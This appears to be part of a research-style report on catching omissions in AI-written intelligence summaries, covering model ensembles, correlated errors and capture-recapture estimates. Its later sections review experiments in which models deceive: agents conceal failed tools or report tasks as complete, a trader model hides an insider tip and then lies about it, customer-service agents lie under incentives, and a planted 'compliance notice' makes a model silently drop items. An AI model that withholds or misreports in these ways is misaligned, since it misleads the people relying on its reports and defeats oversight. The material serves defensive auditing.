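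A majority vote helps with easy items. If each of three models independently has an 80% chance of including an item, at least two will include it 90% of the time. But if each has only a 30% chance, the vote keeps the item 22% of the time, which is worse than using one model. Taking the union, which keeps every item that any model includes, would keep it 66% of the time. The vote does the most harm to the items that are already most likely to be missed. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes the same failure in question answering, where a vote amplifies errors if only a minority of the answers are correct.

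Both methods work less well when the models tend to miss the same items. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, represent this with a hidden factor that affects every model, such as the difficulty of a question. A correlation of 0 means the models err independently, and 1 means equally accurate models always err on the same questions. The table applies their statistical model to the running example, with 20 key items and summarisers that each omit one in five.

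| Method | Items missing, independent errors | Items missing, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One summary | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Union of two | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Union of three | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Majority of three | 2.1 | 3.2 |

Adding more voters doesn't solve the problem. Turkmen and colleagues prove that the error rate of even the best way of combining yes-or-no answers stops falling at a floor:

floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(error rate of one model) ÷ √correlation)

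Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an error rate of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5, the floor is 0.117, so a vote among any number of such models would still drop at least 2.3 of the 20 items on average.

The closest practical test of the union comes from medical reviews, where researchers screen thousands of abstracts and must not miss a relevant study. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* compared two rules on 800 abstracts. Accepting an abstract only if both screeners selected it gave higher precision on average, while accepting it if either did found more of the relevant studies. With the either-screener rule, 66 pairs of two models, or of a model and a human, missed no relevant studies. The researchers tried many combinations on the same development data, so some of those perfect scores may be due to luck.

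*Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews* (2026) found that at least one of three models selected each of the 15 studies that the human reviewers finally included. By the formula used for planted items, finding 15 out of 15 is still compatible with a miss rate of 18%. The researchers also ran this analysis only after seeing their data.

Choosing the best of several summaries is no substitute for combining them, because a judge that returns one candidate unchanged can't recover what the others found (*Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners for BioASQ*, 2026). In that study's tests on biomedical questions, combining the lists from several models gave higher recall but lower F1 than GPT-5.5 alone, because some of the additions were wrong. An analyst who checks each addition can remove the wrong ones, but this takes time.

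### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the results of two public leaderboards. On the one run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models had answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and on Stanford's HELM, 71 models had answered 14,042. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

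On Hugging Face the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% if models picked wrong answers at random. On HELM it was 60%, compared with 33%. Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would be drawn to them too.

More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. On HELM, the regression coefficients imply that two models of average accuracy from different developers choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and that two models one standard deviation above average do so about 74% of the time. A shared developer adds only two percentage points. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy adds about five points, a shared developer adds seven, and a shared architecture adds eight.

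Models from different companies can also make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them.

A test with newer models found even more agreement. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 questions with four possible answers each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer.

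All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five. If they had erred independently, their individual scores imply that they would all have been right on about three questions and all wrong on none. One of the five questions they all missed was about an official resolution whose text wasn't in the prompt. Similarly, if search software filters out a report from a summariser's input, adding more models that read the same selection can't recover it.

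The 98.4% is encouraging for the union, but some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses among four options, and a summariser has no options to guess from.

Manrique and colleagues also found that models grouped by ability, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is weaker evidence of shared errors than Kim and colleagues' measure provides, because Manrique and colleagues' measure also counts agreement on correct answers, and two accurate models have to agree on most questions.

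Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.51 million estimates from 15 small open models and found that the average of thirty answers from one model was only 1.7% more accurate than a single answer. Thirty answers from one model were statistically equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models would be equivalent to about 1.65. However, they tested averages, which can't remove an error that every answer shares, whereas a union of several models' summaries includes an item if any one of them found it.

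### Evidence from summaries

The leaderboard, law and estimation studies all tested question answering, which differs from summarising in two ways. A summariser has to decide what to look for, whereas a question specifies this. A multiple-choice question also has several wrong answers, but a fact can be omitted in only one way, so the share of identical wrong answers can't be converted into the share of omissions that two summaries have in common.

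The most direct test is *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, which had 13 models summarise 581 documents at lengths from 10 to 200 words. The researchers broke the content into single claims and recorded which ones each summary included. Models from the same family did not consistently agree with each other more than with models from other families. The models largely prioritised the same information, but their priorities matched experts' only weakly.

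For example, all three physicians gave statistical results in medical trials the top importance rating of 5, but the models' summaries implied a rating of about 2.5. A second model would probably leave out the same results, so comparing the two summaries would show no difference. But when the researchers asked models to rate the importance of these results directly, the rating was 4.0.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and each summary condensed a single document. A more relevant test could reuse the RAGTIME evaluation, in which assessors marked many systems' reports against the same lists of questions. Researchers could count how many of the questions that one system missed were answered by another, without paying for new assessments. Nobody appears to have published that analysis.

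### Estimating what every model missed

The union can't include an item that no model found, but the overlap between two summaries gives an estimate of how many such items there are. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark and release the animals they catch, then see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one summary contains 16 key items and another contains 15, with 12 in common. The second found 12 of the first summary's 16 items, or 75%. If it found 75% of all the key items, its own 15 must be 75% of the total, which is therefore 20:

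estimated total = items in first × items in second ÷ items in both = 16 × 15 ÷ 12 = 20

Together the summaries contain 19 different items (16 + 15 − 12), so the estimate is that one item is missing from both.

This simple formula is unreliable for small numbers. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, derive a better estimate of the number missed:

missed by both = (first − both + 1) × (second − both + 1) ÷ both

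Here that gives 5 × 4 ÷ 12, or about 1.7, with a standard deviation of 1.9, so the true number could easily be zero or four.

If the summaries have 14 items in common instead of 12, the simple formula gives 16 × 15 ÷ 14, or about 17. Together the summaries contain 17 items, so nothing seems to be missing, and Webster and Kemp's formula estimates only 0.4 missing items. But the reports still contain 20 key items, so three are missing from both summaries.

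This happens if both models always omit the same three items, perhaps because they come from rough translations. The models then choose from the other 17, and even if those choices are independent, their expected overlap is 16 × 15 ÷ 17, or about 14. The formula therefore gives about 17, which is the number of items these two models can find, and the summaries contain no evidence of the other three.

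Webster and Kemp warn that two searchers will overrate their search if some items are much harder to find than others, but they argue that a low estimate of the number missed is better than none. That is reasonable for their example, a medical literature search in which two people found 271 papers between them and probably missed about four. For an intelligence reader, an estimate of zero could be worse than no estimate, because the reader might mistake it for evidence that the summary is complete. An agency should therefore report the result as "at least this many missed".

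Other errors raise the estimate. If the matching software misses one shared item because the summaries word it differently, the overlap falls from 12 to 11 and the estimated total rises to nearly 22. An invented claim that a reviewer mistakes for a key item also raises the estimate, so a person has to check the items before anyone counts them.

With three summaries, the estimate can use the number of items that appear in exactly one summary and in exactly two:

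missed by all three ≈ (items in one)² ÷ (3 × items in two)

If six items appear in only one summary and four appear in exactly two, about three are missing from all the summaries. Adding more summaries still doesn't reveal items that all the models tend to omit. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies a related estimate to samples from language models, notes that the estimate tends to be too low and covers only what the same sampling process might still produce.

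### Making the summaries more independent

The evidence suggests that using a second model from another developer may help only a little. It is better to choose a model that includes what the first one misses. Suppose the current summariser misses four items on past reports with an answer key. A candidate with coverage of 0.70 that includes three of those items is more useful than one with coverage of 0.85 that includes only one. Turkmen and colleagues recommend choosing models this way. They illustrate the point with a single medical question, chosen for the purpose, which a mixed group of models with an average accuracy of 72% answered correctly and a stronger group, mostly GPT models averaging 81%, answered incorrectly.

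Each model should also receive the reports in a different random order, because *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023), like the studies of debates and news articles, links summary quality to where the important information appears in the input.

Changing a model's instructions is more promising when the new instructions set a different task. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each member of a team a different prompt, but the improvement was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, changed the error by about 1% at most. Changing the task made a larger difference in the study of what models treat as important, where GPT-4o's direct ratings of importance had a correlation of 0.53 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.25 for its choices when summarising.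 A second model could therefore rate or list important facts instead of writing another summary. Giving models opposed roles is another option, mainly for countering deliberate omission.

Instructing the second model to look for what other summaries usually miss would help the two summaries cover more items between them, but it would make the capture-recapture estimate of missing items too high. The second model would avoid the obvious items, which would shrink the overlap, and the formula gives a higher estimate when the overlap is smaller.

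A separate search of the full collection for each model would also expose some losses from filtering.

### Sorting out harmless differences

Most differences between summaries don't matter. In the study of 13 models, repeated runs of the same model scored only about 0.75 to 0.80 for agreement on which claims to include, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers suspect that each document has minor facts that may or may not make it into the summary. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (2026) cites agreement of 0.42 to 0.73, on a similar scale, between different models that screened the same abstracts.

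Suppose each summary in the example contains 60 facts, of which 44 are in both. The analyst then has to check the 16 facts that appear only in the second summary. If the summaries share 12 key items, three of those 16 facts are key, and adding them raises coverage from 0.80 to 0.95. About one check in five is then useful, compared with about one in 85 when reading uncited reports at random. If the summaries share 14 key items, only one of the 16 facts is key, and adding it raises coverage to 0.85.

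Each extra model adds to the list, so it helps to know how many to use. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence of LLMs for Robust Biomedical QA* (2025) tested every union of 13 models on biomedical questions. Unions of six did best, and larger ones were no better than the six-model set they contained. The best number depends on the models and the task.

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, suggest some ways to shorten the work. In their system, several models independently look for mistakes in long chains of reasoning. Each model must say where the mistake is, quote the text, grade how serious the mistake is and drop any criticism vague enough to apply to a different problem. A similar rule for summaries would require the second model to quote the line in the source report, so that an analyst could judge most differences in under a minute.

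In one version of the system, a finding stands if a majority of the models endorse it or if none contests it. Unlike a plain majority vote, this rule can keep a finding that only one model made. On a test of 200 solutions to competition maths problems, three copies of one open model working together outscored Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each working alone, by up to 12 points. That comparison leaves out GPT-5.4, the strongest single judge in the study. The gain can't be credited to pooling alone, because after the first round either the models debated the findings or a judge reread the text with all the findings available.

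Software could also rank the differences by importance, for example with the method that Lin and colleagues trained on clinicians' past summaries. The ranking should only set the order in which an analyst reads the differences. If software deleted the low-ranked ones, it could remove the plasma order even though one model had found it.

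## When the summariser withholds information on purpose: experiments on deliberate omission

The plasma order could also be missing because something in the system favours leaving it out. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as "a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate factual information" that creates or maintains a belief the model considers false. Deliberate omission is a form of concealment in which the model has the key item but leaves it out so that the reader wrongly believes the summary is complete. The purpose may be the model's own or that of whoever instructed it.

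*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups omission with fabrication and "pragmatic distortion", or true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. All 50 benchmarks surveyed in the paper test fabrication, but only 18% test omission, partly because testing for omission requires specifying what the model should have said.

Deliberate omission can arise in three ways, and the evidence for each is different.

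- *Someone tells the model to slant, or trains it to.* Researchers have produced this with ordinary prompts. A trained slant appears in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), where DeepSeek-R1's private reasoning on politically sensitive topics mentioned more of the question's keywords than its answers did. A longer text will usually contain more keywords, so this is suggestive rather than conclusive.
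- *The model hides its own failures.* This is common in tests, even when nobody gives the model a reason to deceive.
- *The model has an aim of its own.* The examples come from scenarios that researchers built, in which the set-up supplies the aim. In *When Agents Collude* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B played a trader who acted on an insider tip, and its private reasoning planned to leave the tip out of the report to the manager. When the manager asked about it, the model replied that it had relied solely on public data, so the omission had become a false statement.

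### Summaries of one ruling for opposed parties

*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) tested whether models slant their summaries when prompted to serve a particular legal role. It used 200 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal and half private law. OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B summarised each ruling four times. For criminal cases, the prompts specified a judge, a prosecutor, a defence attorney or no role. For private law cases, attorneys for the plaintiff and the respondent replaced the prosecutor and the defence attorney. The defence attorney's prompt asked for arguments and facts that supported the client, and for rebuttals of likely counterarguments.

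AI judges listed the facts in each ruling, labelled them as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to one side, and checked which ones each summary included:

slant = share of favourable facts included − share of unfavourable facts included

They did the same for the steps in the court's reasoning. The table gives the scores for criminal cases, where a positive number favours the defendant. Each cell shows the result with GPT-4o as judge, then with a DeepSeek model.

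| Summary written for | Slant in facts | Slant in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Defence attorney | 0.012 / 0.041 | −0.025 / −0.036 |
| Prosecutor | 0.001 / 0.019 | −0.093 / −0.105 |
| Judge | 0.026 / 0.030 | −0.071 / −0.097 |
| No role | 0.047 / 0.048 | −0.044 / −0.061 |

The slant in facts is very small. If a ruling had 25 facts on each side, a score of 0.041 would mean one extra favourable fact. The scores also varied by about as much as the difference between roles, and summaries written without an assigned role favoured the defence more than the defence attorney's did. The pattern is clearer in the reasoning, where the prosecutor's summaries were about 0.07 less favourable to the defendant than the defence attorney's. In private law, the two AI judges disagreed about which side the summaries without a role favoured.

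The summaries differed more by role in how many facts they included. Those written in an attorney role included fewer facts than those written as a judge or with no role, even though o1's defence summaries averaged 670 words and its no-role summaries of the same cases averaged 337. The extra words were probably argument.

Three people with Swiss legal training then read nine summaries for each of ten cases. They rated all of o1's defence summaries as favourable to the defence, compared with less than 20% of its prosecution summaries. They agreed moderately on criminal cases (a kappa of 0.47) and less on private law cases (0.28).

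So people easily saw a slant that barely showed in the fact counts. The raters probably noticed it because a text that rebuts the other side's arguments reads like a defence brief, and because they had other versions to compare it with. Someone reading a single intelligence summary in neutral prose would have neither cue.

### Failures that the report leaves out

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks in which something went wrong. When the file-reading tools didn't work, the final answers failed to mention this in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When the file opened but lacked the information needed, the average was 76.4%. An intelligence summariser could fail in the same way if 30 of 400 reports arrived as unreadable files and the summary didn't mention that it covered only 370.

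Guo and colleagues count a run as deceptive if the final report makes it look more successful than it was, whether or not the model meant to deceive. They suggest that training rewards answers that sound helpful and complete, and that models treat error messages as minor glitches. For three of the models, instructions to report problems and not to guess cut the rate of deceptive runs from 64–83% to 25–50%. Dropping a required answer format also lowered the rate, which is a warning for agencies that make a model fill in fixed headings.

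These models date from 2025 or earlier. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tested newer ones in simulated everyday applications such as email, shopping and music. They turned 257 tasks into 477 variants, each with a source of pressure:

- an order from someone in authority;
- a threat to the model's future use;
- a sponsor's preference;
- a broken tool or file;
- a user who favours a particular answer;
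- a limit on the number of queries.

In every variant, the model could have reported honestly. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the nine models tested, also served as the judge, comparing each model's reports with the log of what that model had seen and done.

| Model | Runs with a clear verdict | Judged deceptive | Labelled as concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 472 | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 405 | 1.7% | 0 |
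| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 466 | 2.1% | 5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 465 | 6.2% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 466 | 12.7% | 14 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 465 | 14.2% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 414 | 15.0% | 11 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 468 | 16.5% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 459 | 24.8% | 18 |

Concealment accounts for 69 of the 414 deceptive runs that the AI judge could classify, and about 1.7% of all runs with a clear verdict. Most of the other deceptive runs contained an explicit false claim. The concealment figure understates omission because the judge had to label any event that included a false claim as falsification. For example, if a model imported eight of ten files but reported importing all ten, the two missing files didn't also count as concealed. The judge may also have missed some omissions, as the judges in Fox and colleagues' study did.

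In one case that closely resembles a slanted summary, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add all the recommended songs to a playlist, but a supposed compliance notice in the workflow told it to exclude some. The model obeyed the notice and reported the task complete without mentioning the exclusions. An instruction planted in a source report could cause the same kind of undisclosed omission in an intelligence summary.

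Models don't always need pressure to deceive. Zhang and colleagues reran 24 tasks on which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived, this time delaying the authority figure's notice until the fifteenth turn. Six runs were still deceptive, and in four of them the notice never arrived. *DecepEval* (2026) likewise found some deception in neutral runs, and more when it induced agents to deceive, in all three of its task types.

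### Did the model know?

An omission can be deliberate only if the model had the missing fact. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the judge label an omission as concealment only if it could cite evidence that the model had learned the fact before writing the misleading report. The result of an action could count as known only from the next turn.

In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 18 models play a customer-service agent. Before each conversation, the model received the policy and the customer's record and answered a neutral question, such as whether the customer was entitled to a refund. A private instruction then gave the model a business reason to deny the claim, without telling it to lie. The researchers scored only conversations in which the customer was owed something and the model had answered the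 neutral question correctly.

With the incentive alone, the models made false claims in about 24% of these conversations on average, and in about 69% when told to lie. Without a conflicting incentive, the rate was at most 2.1% for each of the 16 models reported. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in over half of the conversations with the incentive, while GPT-5.5 never did. The AI judge's labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 60 conversations (kappa = 0.815).

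The study counted a lie only when the judge could quote a false claim, and it didn't measure how often an agent simply kept quiet. But among the 15 models with saved conversations, 67% of the lies told under the incentive came in conversations where the agent never disclosed what the customer was owed.

Neither method transfers directly to a summariser. An agent in an email task learns facts one by one, but a summariser receives all 400 reports at once, so a log would show only that it had received the facts it left out. A tester could borrow the neutral question and ask the model separately whether the commander needs to know about the plasma order. But the study of 13 models found that models rated statistical results as important when asked and still left them out of summaries, though they had no incentive to do so. Leaving out a fact the model knows therefore doesn't prove that it did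 so on purpose.

Comparing summaries written under two prompts would be better evidence. If the plasma order appears in 18 of 20 summaries written under the normal prompt, but in only 6 of 20 after the tester adds a reason to play down the threat, the added reason is the likely cause of the drop. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on a large set of source reports.

### What intent changes about each check

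Also, no one appears to have tested the five checks against a summariser that withholds information on purpose, so the following argument is based on how the checks work.

Sampling audits lose the least effectiveness when omission is deliberate, provided that software outside the model's control draws the sample after the summary is final. Nobody can then predict which reports the analyst will read, so a withheld report is as likely to be sampled as an overlooked one. If the system withholds one report on the same subject every day, a daily sample of 60 from the 340 uncited reports has an 86% chance of including at least one withheld report within ten working days, and 98% within twenty. An analyst who recognises only half of the key items would have a 60% chance of catching one in ten days. Each omission found will look like an ordinary oversight, so auditors should record its subject and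 watch for clusters.

A planted item works as a test only if the model processes it like a real report. Analysts can be asked to pick out the fakes, but a model might detect differences that they miss. The agency can also compare the results for planted items with the audit of real ones. If all 59 planted items on a subject reach the summaries but the audit finds that a fifth of the real items don't, the planted items were unrepresentative. They may have been too easy, or the model may have distinguished them from real reports. Either way, the perfect score was not evidence about real reporting.

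Good coverage scores on test requests don't rule out withholding on other days, a weakness already seen with systems that know the test. The scores are also too coarse. If one of the 20 key items each day concerns a withheld subject, average coverage falls only from 0.80 to 0.76. Independent errors alone would make the daily score vary with a standard deviation of about 0.09, which would hide the drop. Scoring each sensitive subject separately would make the drop easier to see.

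Links to the source reports reveal deliberate withholding no better than they reveal ordinary omissions. The list of uncited reports is still useful if conventional software, not the summariser, compiles it. The summariser's own explanation for leaving out a report is much weaker evidence, because the trading model continued to withhold information when the manager questioned it.

A second model helps catch deliberate omissions only if it isn't also led to withhold the same information. The evidence for using another developer's model is stronger here than it was for shared errors, because Liu and colleagues' models reacted very differently to the same incentive. But another developer's model offers little protection if both models read the same slanted prompt or planted instruction. A different person should therefore write the second model's prompt, and someone should check the source reports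 for planted instructions before either model receives them.

The human reader is a weaker safeguard than any of these. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a language model played a customer who could look up the policy. It caught 72% of the lies told under the incentive when it began with low trust in the agent, and 32% when it began with high trust. These figures don't measure how people behave, but they fit the pattern of physicians who trusted their AI drafts and missed the faults in them.

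### Should ordinary error come first?

The available evidence mostly supports the objection that ordinary error is far more common than deliberate omission and should set an agency's priorities. Commercial medical scribes left out a verified fact in 15.4% of notes, with no known reason to withhold anything. In AgentDecept, the judge found concealment in 1.7% of runs, even though every task had pressure built in. The tasks and definitions differ too much for a close comparison of the two rates. But even the high rates in Guo and colleagues' study may come from habits of training, and *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) found that several models slanted news summaries more than human writers did.

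Suppose a summariser drops 20% of the key items on any subject by mistake. If there is also a probability *p* that it deliberately withholds everything on that subject, the expected loss rises by 0.8*p*. Withholding would add as much loss as ordinary error only if *p* reached 25%.

The answer changes if the agency counts developments that never reach the reader. Random errors would leave a development out of five summaries in a row only once in 3,125 cases, so when one is missing from all five, withholding is the more likely cause if *p* exceeds about 0.03%. If the reports always fall in a neglected middle third, the chance of five random omissions rises to one in 32, and *p* would have to exceed about 3% for withholding to be more likely.

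Nobody has measured *p* for an intelligence summariser, and rates from experiments that deliberately apply pressure don't estimate it. An agency can still start with secret samples recorded by subject, because they reveal a persistent gap whatever its cause. Tests for intent are worth adding for the few subjects on which an adversary, a supplier or someone inside the agency would gain from the reader's ignorance.
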